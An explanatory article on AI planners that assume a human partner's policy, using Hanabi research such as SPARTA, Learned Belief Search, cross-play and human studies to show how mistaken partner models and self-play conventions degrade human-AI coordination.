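# AI assistants that plan around a human policy the human never agreed to

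## What does it mean to plan around someone else's policy?

When an AI assistant works with a person, the value of its action usually depends on what the person does next. A robot can hold out a part, for example, but the worker has to take it. Many systems therefore predict what the person will do and choose actions to fit. This works well when the prediction is right, but it causes problems when the prediction assumes a scheme that the person never accepted and may not know exists.

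The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning and game theory. A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in every situation, or how likely it is to take each possible action. People have policies in this sense too, though nobody could write theirs down. An assistant's partner model is the policy it attributes to the human when it plans. A belief is the set of probabilities an agent assigns, given what it has observed, to things it cannot see, such as the human's goal or a face-down card. A rollout is a simulated continuation of the interaction, which the assistant uses to estimate how good an action is. A best response is the policy that does best when paired with a given partner policy. If J(π, h) is the average total reward when the assistant follows π and the human follows h, the best response to h is the π that makes J(π, h) largest. Because the assistant does not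 have h, it computes a best response to its partner model, ĥ.

The assistant uses these pieces to plan in a loop. After the human acts, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hidden fact x is proportional to its old probability times ĥ(action | x), the chance that the partner model would have acted this way if x were true. For each available action, the assistant then draws possible situations from the belief and runs rollouts, using the partner model to simulate the human. It takes the action with the highest average reward and waits for the human's next move. Because the assistant uses the partner model both to interpret the human's past actions and to predict future ones, a mistake in the model can distort its beliefs about the present as well as its forecast.

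### A worked example

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) uses a task with two forks to show how much depends on the partner model. In a simplified version, the assistant chooses at the first fork. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second fork, where the human chooses between right, which gives a reward of 1, and left, which gives −1. The assistant advises the human to go right.

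If the partner model always follows advice, the assistant values the risky branch at 1 and takes it. Suppose the real human follows the advice with probability a. The branch is then worth a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1, which beats the safe 0.5 only if a exceeds 0.75. If the human complies 60 percent of the time, the branch is worth 0.2, and the assistant has given up a sure 0.5 for it. More computation would not help, because every rollout with the obedient partner model ends in +1. If the simulated human complied at the true rate, about 600 of 1,000 rollouts would end in +1 and 400 in −1, for an average near 0.2.

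In Dieckow and Murena's own version the human makes both choices and accepts each suggestion with probability α. When declining, this inexperienced user goes left at the first fork and flips a coin at the second. Left alone, the user earns 0.5. With an assistant that always suggests the ideal action, the average becomes (1 − α)/2 + α², which is above 0.5 only if α is above one half. For a user who accepts a quarter of the suggestions it is about 0.44, so advice that would be perfect for a perfect follower is worse than no advice. (The two thresholds turn out to be the same condition: someone who accepts half of all suggestions and otherwise flips a coin goes right at the second fork three times out of four.)

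Overestimating compliance can also do more harm than underestimating it. In the simplified task, an assistant that underestimates a takes the sure 0.5 and forgoes at most another 0.5, while one that overestimates it can end up with −1. In Dieckow and Murena's tests with simulated users in a small grid world, performance similarly fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept.

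The assistant can also use the human's past actions to update its estimate of a. Suppose it considers two kinds of human equally likely: a reliable kind who follows advice 95 percent of the time, and an indifferent kind who follows it half the time. The average a is 0.725, the risky branch is worth 0.45, and the assistant goes left. If it first sees the human accept an earlier suggestion, the probability of the reliable kind rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.66. The average a rises to about 0.79 and the branch is worth about 0.59, so a single accepted suggestion makes the assistant go right instead. Whether that change is wise depends on whether real people come in those two kinds, which the calculation cannot show.

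In the ideal case, where we could accurately predict what people will do in any situation, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020). *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result about a helper and a human who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. The motivating example is a driver who overrides a self-driving car because of an exaggerated fear of rare events. The human plays a best response according to their mistaken beliefs. A helper that knows those beliefs does at least as well as one that assumes the human shares its own, because the informed helper could always choose the uninformed helper's policy.

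The same paper gives an upper bound on how much the uninformed helper can lose, but the bound is loose. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. When γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the probabilities in the two models of the world differ by less than about 0.06. It therefore gives little assurance to a designer who hopes that users see the world as the machine does.

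### Conventions and common knowledge

People build partner models by putting themselves in the other person's place. In his 1969 philosophical study *Convention*, David Lewis explains that if I know what you believe and want, and that you are moderately rational, I can replicate your reasoning to work out what you will probably do. When each of us depends on the other, your reasoning includes a guess about me, so my copy of it has to include your copy of mine, and so on. Lewis stresses that one person does all this alone, by working out the consequences of his own beliefs, without interacting with the other. A planner's rollouts likewise simulate the partner without any interaction.

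Replicating another person's reasoning may not settle what to do. Two people who want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants can keep copying each other's reasoning and still not settle on one. Lewis calls this a coordination problem: several combinations of actions would suit everybody, but people have to choose the same one. A convention is a standing solution to such a problem. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes, and residents fell into the practice of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. It would have worked nearly as well for the other person to ring back while the original caller waited.

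The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold and are common knowledge among them:

- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same order;
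- everyone wants universal conformity, given that all but at most one person conform;
- everyone would likewise want universal conformity to some rival regularity, incompatible with this one, if all but at most one person followed that instead.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary, meaning they could have been otherwise. Common knowledge is stronger than everyone knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis required only that people have reason to believe at each level, not that they actually think infinitely many thoughts. He later regretted the term "common knowledge" because people can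 have reason to believe something false.

According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this account is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, though critics have attacked nearly every clause, including the one on common knowledge. AI researchers use the word "convention" more loosely. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) describe conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. That meaning is useful only if both partners follow the regularity. This looser sense does not require common knowledge, so researchers can speak of a program's conventions even when its partner has never heard of them.

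### Agreed, habitual and attributed schemes

Agreement is the most direct way to start a convention. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood until they assign each man a compass direction. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them. Each man still walks off in his own direction because he expects the others to keep to theirs.

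An agreement that its parties do not keep is not a convention. Replying to a critic in the article *Convention*, Lewis (1976) gives the example of the Hague Convention of 1907, whose parties promised to refrain from undeclared war. Most of their later wars were undeclared, so there was no regularity and therefore no convention. A convention can still be habitual. We eat soup with a spoon without thinking about it, but we would start thinking if we ever expected everyone else to use a funnel.

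A scheme that the assistant attributes to the human exists only in the assistant's partner model. The human has not agreed to it and does not follow it by habit. It is not a convention by Lewis's definition, because the human neither conforms to it nor expects anything from it. But the planner runs its rollouts the same way whether the partner model is based on a promise, long acquaintance with the human, or a designer's guess.

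Whether a person agreed to a policy affects how confident an assistant can be that they will follow it, and Lewis shows that a joint plan can require high confidence. In one of his payoff tables, doing your part pays 3 if your partner does theirs and −26 if not, while the safer alternative pays 0 or 1. You should do your part only if you are more than 90 percent confident that your partner will do theirs. An agreement can make both parties that confident because each saw the other make it. Habit can too, if there are many consistent precedents, but precedents may be few or ambiguous. Suppose that yesterday I phoned you, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you phone me and the line drops again. Yesterday's success fits both the rule that I ring back and the rule that the original caller rings back, but today those rules conflict. An assistant that infers a person's habits from a few recorded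 actions faces the same ambiguity.

A partner model can also be accurate about the people who supplied its data but wrong about the user, because conventions vary between groups. Lewis remarks that philosophers as a whole have no convention for using quotation marks, although smaller groups of them do.

### How training with copies produces unspoken agreements

Many of the policies that AI assistants attribute to humans are unplanned by-products of self-play, a common training method in which an agent learns by interacting with a copy of itself. Self-play does little harm in two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that such games may have several equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), but these are interchangeable, so a player can play their half of one against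 an opponent's half of another and lose nothing. In cooperative games, the equilibria may not be interchangeable, so players can lose by combining halves of different ones.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for matching on any of nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth. Strangers who think it through should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. If each picks at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11.

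In self-play, the agent trains with a copy of itself and at first pulls levers more or less at random. The expected payoff of a full-value lever equals the probability that the copy also pulls it, so if one lever's probability happens to rise to 12 percent while the others stay near 10, that lever has a slightly higher expected payoff. Training then makes both copies more likely to pull it, which raises its expected payoff further, until the agent pulls only that lever. Another run, with different random variation early in training, settles on a different lever. In the experiment, self-play agents received the full 1.0 payoff during training but failed entirely to coordinate with agents from independent runs.

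Researchers expose such private arrangements through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. J(A, B) is the average reward when the first seat comes from run A and the second from run B. For two players, the cross-play score is ½[J(A, B) + J(B, A)], and the self-play score of run A is J(A, A). A cross-play score far below the self-play score means that the agents rely on something a newcomer does not share. The arrangement can be trivial. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents who must pick the same card out of five. Agents from one run learn to pick green every time, and agents from another learn to pick purple. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid each other, and that crash half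 the time when they meet a robot from another run.

Each of these agents learned a policy that is a best response to a partner with the same policy, though nobody programmed it to prefer green or to swerve left. When a human replaces that partner, the agent keeps playing the same best response, whether or not it contains an explicit partner model.

### Hanabi

Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four when there are four or five players, and can see every hand but their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens and identifies all the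 cards of one colour or rank in one partner's hand. Discarding restores a token and is allowed only when one is missing. A played card succeeds if it is the next one its colour needs. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also restores a token if one is missing. After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when someone has drawn the last card and every player has had one more turn. The team scores one point per card in the stacks, up to 25, or zero if it lost all its lives, though much early research still counted the cards in the stacks in that case.

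Hints are too scarce to identify every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, but it wants to play 25 cards, and identifying a card requires knowing both its colour and its rank. So players infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner uses a token to tell you that one of your cards is red, the rules guarantee only that it is red. Most people will infer that they should play it, because the partner would otherwise have little reason to give the hint.

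Human teams reach such understandings by studying written guides together, or over many games with the same partners. One community of online players, whose games Fukushima and Puphal analyse, publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Programs have often been built as if the understanding already existed. FireFlower, a hand-written Hanabi program with human-style conventions, follows the planning loop almost literally. It tracks what everyone's actions imply under its conventions, models a probability distribution over the partner's replies to each possible move, and picks the move with the best expected result. SmartBot, another hand-written program, interprets play as if all its partners followed SmartBot's policy. Some later search methods similarly plan around a blueprint policy, a joint policy that all players are assumed to have agreed on beforehand.

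HatBot, which Bard and colleagues tested with five players, takes the idea furthest. It works out a recommended action for each partner, gives each recommendation a number, adds the numbers with modular arithmetic (which wraps around like a clock), and encodes the total in its choice of hint. Each partner can see everyone else's cards, so one who knows the code can work out the recommendations meant for the others, subtract them from the total, and recover their own. Bard and colleagues think people could learn this code, but someone who hasn't learned it would take the hint as only a remark about, say, a red card.

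## What goes wrong inside the planner when the human does something else?

HatBot's code is useless to a partner who has not learned it, but that does not show which step of the planning loop breaks. The steps are easier to inspect in SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents), because its designers state exactly what it assumes about the partner. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) used it to strengthen existing Hanabi programs in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*.

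### How SPARTA chooses a move

SPARTA starts from a blueprint policy, such as the hand-written SmartBot or a neural network trained in self-play. The blueprint is deterministic, so it prescribes exactly one action for each player in every situation. Lerer and colleagues assume that the blueprint is common knowledge among the players. In the basic version, single-agent search, the players also agree that only one of them, the searcher, will ever depart from it.

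The searcher keeps a belief about what it cannot see, which in two-player Hanabi means its own hand. There can be nearly 10 million possibilities. Let x be a possible hidden state, a the partner's latest action and o what the searcher observes next. As before, ĥ is the partner model, which here is the partner's half of the blueprint. The belief B then changes as follows:

new B(x) = B(x) · ĥ(a | x) · P(o | x, a) / Σₓ′ B(x′) · ĥ(a | x′) · P(o | x′, a)

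The numerator multiplies the product from the planning loop's Bayesian update by the chance of the new observation. The denominator sums this result over all possible states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Because the blueprint is deterministic, ĥ(a | x) is always 1 or 0, and the update works by elimination. For each hand it might hold, the searcher computes the action the blueprint prescribes for a partner who sees that hand. If the partner did something else, the hand's probability becomes zero. Suppose three hands are equally likely, and the blueprint prescribes a discard for the first and third but a hint for the second. If the partner discards, the second hand is eliminated and the other two each have a probability of one half.

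When its turn comes, the searcher has about 20 moves to choose from. For each one, it draws hands from the belief, simulates the move, and plays the game to the end with everyone, including itself, following the blueprint. After at least 100 rollouts per move, it stops simulating moves that are clearly behind. It then makes the move with the highest average score if that move beats the blueprint's move by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise it makes the blueprint's move.

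With SmartBot as the blueprint, letting one player search raised the average two-player score from 22.99 to 24.21 out of 25, and the share of perfect games from 30 to 59 percent. Lerer and colleagues also prove that search can lower the expected score by at most 2TΔ|A|/√N, where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible rewards, |A| the number of actions and N the number of rollouts per move. For a 60-turn game with 20 possible moves and 10,000 rollouts, the bound is 600 points, though the maximum score is 25. The bound is useful only because it shrinks towards zero as N grows.

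The proof assumes that the searcher's belief is exact and that everyone else follows the blueprint. If either assumption fails, extra rollouts only bring the average closer to a wrong value. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that SPARTA assumes perfect knowledge of the other players' policies. They consider this reasonable for self-driving cars from a single company or robots on a factory team, and they leave imperfect partner models to future work. A model of a human partner is usually imperfect, and the calculation can then fail in four ways.

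### No hidden state explains the action

Suppose the blueprint always has players play a card they know is playable. The human knows from earlier hints that her leftmost card is playable, but she loses track and discards another card. The searcher considers every hand it might hold, and for each one the blueprint would have had her play the leftmost card. All the probabilities become zero, so the denominator is zero too, and the formula gives 0/0.

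Such a belief has null support, meaning that it gives no state a positive probability, so the searcher has no hands to sample for its rollouts. Hu, Wu and colleagues warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) that this can happen to SPARTA when partners deviate even slightly from the blueprint.

This failure can occur without any humans. Lerer and colleagues let both players search, each wrongly assuming that the other was following SmartBot. The players sometimes made moves that SmartBot would not have made with any possible hand, which left no possible hands in their partner's beliefs. To keep the program running, the researchers added some uncertainty to the partner model, so that an unexpected action no longer eliminated every hand.

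Null support is at least easy to detect, because a program can check whether its belief is empty. If it is, the program can fall back on the blueprint or on grounded information, meaning what the partner's actions reveal under the rules alone.

### The planner draws a confident but false inference

More often, some hidden state does explain the human's action, but it is the wrong one. Suppose a card in the planner's hand is playable with probability 0.3. In the partner model, the human gives a colour hint for every playable card and for no other. The human now gives a colour hint for this card. Under the assumed convention the hint has probability 1 if the card is playable and 0 if it is not, so the new belief is

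0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1.

But this human gives such a hint half the time whether or not the card is playable, perhaps because they like to describe their partner's hand. The hint is then equally likely in both cases, and the correct belief is

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3.

If a successful play is worth +1 and a failed one −1, the planner calculates an average of +1 from playing the card. The real average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, but the planner produces no error message. If the human gives no hint, the planner's estimate of the chance that the card is playable falls to 0. It may then throw away a card that still has a 30 percent chance of being playable, again without an error message.

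The obvious repair, adding a small error rate to the partner model, barely changes the result. Suppose the modeled partner breaks the convention 1 percent of the time, so that the hint has probability 0.99 for a playable card and 0.01 for any other. The belief that a hinted card is playable is then 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.007), or about 0.977, and the expected value of playing it is still about 0.95. The assumed error rate would have to reach 30 percent before the belief fell to one half and playing was no longer worthwhile.

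A planner with a fixed slip rate does not learn from its failures either. It models the human as someone who follows the convention and occasionally slips, but this human never followed it. Under that model, the chance that three hinted cards in a row are unplayable is about 1 in 80,000, while with the real human it is about one in three. Even after three such failures, the planner would interpret a fourth hint exactly as it did the first. (In Hanabi, the third failed play would end the game before a fourth hint.)

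### Rollouts predict help that does not come

A planner can also mispredict what happens next even when its belief about the present is correct. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, the human holds the red 2, and the planner knows that it holds the red 3. The planner considers spending a token to hint at the red 2. In every rollout, the simulated partner plays the 2 at once and the planner follows with the 3, so the hint seems to bring two points. The real human takes the hint as a request to keep the card safe and discards something else, so the planner has spent the token and still can't play its 3.

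The planner must then interpret a discard that its partner model did not predict. If the blueprint would have discarded here only when the planner held some other urgent card, the planner will infer on its next turn that it holds one, and that inference may be wrong.

When the partner follows the blueprint, the rollouts tend to underestimate the final score, because they model the searcher as stopping its search after the current move, when it will actually search again and find further improvements. Lerer and colleagues found that the predicted final score starts at the blueprint's average and rises as the game goes on. With a human partner, the same rollouts can overestimate the score by including moves that the human never makes.

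Rollouts can also miss help that a partner would be willing to give. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, call it a critical limitation that the searcher assumes its partner will follow the blueprint on all future turns. This means it cannot find a move that works only if the partner also does something new. Checking every two-step combination is impractical, since Hanabi has about 20²⁰ of them. Fickinger and colleagues instead briefly retrain the policy network before each move, for that situation only, using only information that all players share.

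The retraining worked significantly better than SPARTA in a harder version of Hanabi with two information tokens instead of eight. In principle, each player could retrain independently. To simplify the engineering, the researchers ran the retraining once and gave every player the result, so the players in effect made a new agreement before each move. A human partner would need someone to explain the new plan each time.

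### The human misreads the planner's actions

The human may also misread the planner's own moves. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a convention in which a green hint also means that the receiver's rightmost card is playable, and a rival convention in which a yellow hint means this. If the assistant follows the green convention, it may give a yellow hint only to identify yellow cards. A human who follows the yellow convention then plays the rightmost card, and the team may lose a life.

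If the partner follows the blueprint, SPARTA can account for the partner misreading an unusual move. Such a partner responds in a fixed way to what it has observed, so the rollouts include its reaction to the move. The searcher departs from the blueprint only when the move still looks better after that reaction. With a human partner, the rollouts contain the blueprint's reaction instead of the human's.

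Lerer and colleagues' experiment with two independent searchers shows how costly misreading can be. Whenever one player departs from the blueprint, it corrupts the other's beliefs. The researchers therefore varied how large an expected gain a player needed before departing, as well as the uncertainty in the partner model. The average scores were:

| Expected gain needed to depart | Uncertainty 0.05 | Uncertainty 0.1 | Uncertainty 0.2 |
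|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| Above 0.1 | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| Above 0.2 | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| Above 0.5 | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

When the players departed from the blueprint for any gain, they scored about 14, compared with 22.99 for two SmartBots that did not search. Requiring a larger gain recovered most of the loss, but no setting beat the 24.21 scored when only one player searched. Raising the uncertainty above 0.05 lowered the score in every case tested, even where departures were most common. These two players shared a blueprint and a search method. A person who never learned SmartBot's conventions would presumably depart from the blueprint far more, and the assistant cannot reduce those departures by departing less often itself.

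Two players can both search without misreading each other, but they have to agree on much more. In SPARTA's multi-agent version, the players agree in advance on the blueprint, the search procedure and the random seed. After one player searches, the other reruns that search for every hand it might be holding, since the first player could see that hand. It then eliminates the hands that would have led to a different move. This can require millions of searches, so the players wait to do them until later events have ruled out enough hands. With SmartBot, the method raised the average score to 24.48, but a game took about 90 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) instead of 2. A human partner could not reproduce any of these searches.

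### What a learned belief repairs

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced SPARTA's exact update with a neural network, mainly to save computation. The network takes the history of the game and predicts the searcher's hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

P(hand | history) = P(card 1 | history) × P(card 2 | card 1, history) × …

The network learns from a continuous stream of games played by the blueprint, and training raises the probability it gives to the true hand. During play, the searcher samples hands from the network, throws out those that contradict what it can see, and uses the rest for rollouts. In standard Hanabi, this method scored 24.48 and took 47 seconds per game, while exact search scored 24.52 and took 215 seconds.

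The method also avoids SPARTA's null-support failure. A surprising action is just an unusual input to the network, which still produces probabilities for each card. If the network fails to generate enough legal hands, the program plays the blueprint's move. With blueprint partners, the network failed completely in about 1 game in 1,000 when rollouts ran to the end of the game, and in fewer than 1 in 10,000 when rollouts were shorter. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer rollouts led the search into situations that were rare in training.

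The inference can still be wrong even when it avoids a division by zero. A network trained on games in which only playable cards receive colour hints will learn that a hinted card is almost certainly playable. It will predict the same for a human who gives the hint half the time whether or not the card is playable, even though the true probability is still 0.3. The shorter rollouts also depend on the blueprint, because they stop after a set number of moves and use an estimate of the remaining score that the blueprint network learned in self-play.

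In Hu and colleagues' tests, the learned belief predicted hidden cards considerably better than a grounded belief, which uses only the remaining card counts and the literal content of past hints. But the blueprint had played all the test games. The grounded belief may predict better with a human who has other habits, as it does in the 0.3 example.

Learned beliefs may cope with human partners. Hu and colleagues (2022) report that a learned belief often generalises well when people's moves differ from the model's predictions. They trained theirs with models of human play and used it in a Hanabi program whose search stays close to what people do. But they could not collect enough games to test each component separately, so it is unclear how much the learned belief contributed.

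Muglich and colleagues provide a more direct test, with artificial partners. They trained agents on six self-play policies, paired them with policies they had not met, and then added search using a belief learned from only one policy. For the stronger agents, search lowered the average score from 12.36 to 12.03 in one population of partners and from 18.30 to 17.99 in another. It helped the weaker agents in both populations, and in a third test, where the beliefs came from one population and the partners from the other, it helped both kinds of agent. The standard errors were about one point, so the two losses may be chance. Still, the gains were small. In the Learned Belief Search experiments, exact search raised a weak blueprint from 15.38 to 19.53 with a partner that really followed it. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but a gain of four points is clearly not something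 to expect with an unfamiliar partner. (Beliefs learned from many partners did somewhat better, and a later section takes them up.)

Learned Belief Search also has trouble when both players search at once. The network is trained before either player searches, so its predictions are accurate only if the partner follows the blueprint. When both search, each has to interpret moves from a policy the network wasn't trained on. Hu and colleagues therefore call simultaneous search theoretically unsound. In their test it scored 24.34, below the 24.48 for a single searcher but above the 24.08 for the blueprint alone. Simultaneous search can still help when both players stay close to the policy their partner assumes, but it isn't guaranteed to.

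### Why knowing a strategy is not enough

SPARTA requires the blueprint to be common knowledge, not just known to each player. The finesse, a standard Hanabi tactic, shows why the difference matters. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, analyse a simplified version that ignores colours. Alice plays first, then Bob, then Carol. Nobody has played a 1 yet. Bob's leftmost card is a 1, though he does not know it, and Carol holds a 2. Alice could tell Bob about his 1, and he would play it. Instead, she tells Carol about the 2, which is not yet playable. Bob works out that Alice would do this only if he had a 1, so he plays his leftmost card. Carol then plays her 2, so one hint gets two cards played.

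Alice's strategy is to give Carol the hint if Bob has a 1, and otherwise to tell Bob that he has none. If Bob knows this strategy, the hint to Carol proves that he has a 1. If he doesn't know it, he can't rule out that Alice would have given Carol the hint anyway, so he learns nothing about his own card.

Suppose that Bob knows Alice's strategy but she does not know that he does. Bob would make the right inference from a finesse, but Alice cannot count on that. If he did not, he would not play the 1, and Carol might play her 2 too early. Unless Alice knows that Bob knows her strategy, the safe choice is the plain hint to Bob, which gets only one card played.

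The finesse needs only these two levels of knowledge, but some tasks need every level. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider two players who hold the numbers 0 and 1, have told each other their numbers, and must settle on one of them so that the choice is common knowledge. Alice picks the smaller number without announcing it. They prove that her choice is common knowledge if and only if her rule is. If Bob does not know the rule, he cannot tell which number she picked. If he knows it but she does not know that he does, she cannot be sure he has concluded that she picked 0. A gap at any higher level of knowledge about the rule leaves a corresponding gap in knowledge about the choice.

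Suppose a planner now plays Bob and a human plays Alice. The planner's blueprint contains no finesse and gives hints only for playable cards. The planner can see that Carol's 2 is unplayable whatever its own hand contains, so the blueprint rules out Alice's hint for every possible hand, and the belief has null support. Allowing a 1 percent chance that Alice slips prevents this, but the hint then has the same 1 percent probability for every hand. These equal factors cancel in the update, so the belief does not change and the planner does not play its 1.

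Because the planner allows for error, it has treated a message as an accident. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022), a paper on such moves, describes how a human in Bob's position can work out the message. Alice's hint looks disastrous under the prior convention, but Bob knows she is rational, so he concludes that she departed from the convention on purpose and that he should depart from it too.

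When the planner plays Alice and a human plays Bob, the planner needs to predict how Bob will respond. A fully accurate model of his behaviour would be enough, whatever his reasons. But his response depends on what he believes about Alice's strategy, so records of his games with other people may not predict it. He might recognise a finesse from a regular partner but think the same hint from a program is a mistake.

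## How much do teams lose in cooperative games?

Researchers use cross-play to measure how much these failures lower a team's score. In 2019, Bard and colleagues ran the first such tests in Hanabi. They combined learning agents from independent training runs, and the teams scored only slightly more than zero.

Better agents still lost points when paired with unfamiliar partners. Muglich and colleagues tested 13 agents trained by the same self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder, that differed only in their random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 6.26 with one another. They were equally skilled, so the loss of almost 18 points came from mismatched conventions. Twelve agents trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, averaged 23.1 with copies of themselves and 16.88 with one another.

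An agent that does well with unfamiliar programs may still do badly with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected the published scores. One version of the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 21.1 with programs it had not trained with, but only 9.2 with people. An Other-Play agent averaged 22.5 with unfamiliar programs and 15.8 with people. Intentional AI, a hand-written program, scored higher with people (15.0) than with a copy of itself (12.6). These scores come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The two learning agents' scores with people are especially uncertain, because each person played only one game with each agent and the experiment used only two deck orders.

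### What people thought of their AI partners

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 29 adults each played three games of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program from the previous section. Most of the participants considered themselves experienced at the game. They knew they were playing with programs, but not which one they had in a given game. The researchers varied the order and asked for ratings after every game.

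The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to win on both score and ratings, because it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners and SmartBot was not designed for that. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but the ratings clearly favoured SmartBot. In direct comparisons, people preferred it, trusted it more, found it more reliable and easier to understand, and thought it understood them better. Only the ratings of mental workload showed no clear difference.

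The participants' comments help explain the workload result. Some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another comment was "At this point, I don't know what the point is". Siu and colleagues note that Other-Play does not remove every private convention. Some of its agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a person could work out only after watching many games.

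Three participants gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though each had reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 over three games with SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated their own experience highest gave the Other-Play agent lower marks than the 10 novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. If so, the people who know a job best may be the first to reject an assistant with unfamiliar conventions.

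The study had 29 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference in scores. A larger study gives some support to its finding about preferences. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested AI partners with 241 people and found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures of the AI's behaviour did.

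### Building stand-ins for human players

Each session in the 2021 study took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so testing every new agent this way would take a lot of time. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built programs that play roughly as people do and offered them to other researchers as test partners.

The researchers trained behavioural clones, neural networks that predict a player's next move from everything that player has seen so far, on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. This is the website of the online community described earlier, which publishes the H-group conventions. The clones imitated people well in familiar situations but played poorly in unfamiliar ones. When playing with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11 to 18 percent of two-player games and 66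 to 76 percent of three-player games.

The researchers then let the clones improve through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(clone, stand-in).

The self-play loss falls as the team's play improves. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the stand-in's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. In a given situation it is the sum, over all actions, of

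clone(action) × log[clone(action) / stand-in(action)].

If the clone chooses a hint half the time, that hint adds about 0.11 to the sum when the stand-in chooses it 40 percent of the time, and about 1.96 when the stand-in chooses it 1 percent of the time. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. When the researchers set it to zero, the resulting agents coordinated much worse with the clones and the stand-ins, even though those agents had started from the same human data.

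The finished stand-ins, two for each number of players, scored zero in fewer than 0.4 percent of games. To check that they still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues compared their predictions with human moves in games not used in training. The stand-ins' top choice matched the human's move 63 percent of the time with two players and 44 percent with three, compared with 67 and 51 percent for the clones. A situation often allows several sensible moves, so a perfect match is not the goal. The stand-ins were also close to people in how often they gave hints and how much information they had about the cards they played.

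Other researchers cannot download the stand-ins, which might tempt them to train against the test. They get 3,079 human games to learn from and can then play 1,000 evaluation games over the internet. The first results were as follows:

| Agent playing with the stand-ins | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
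| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
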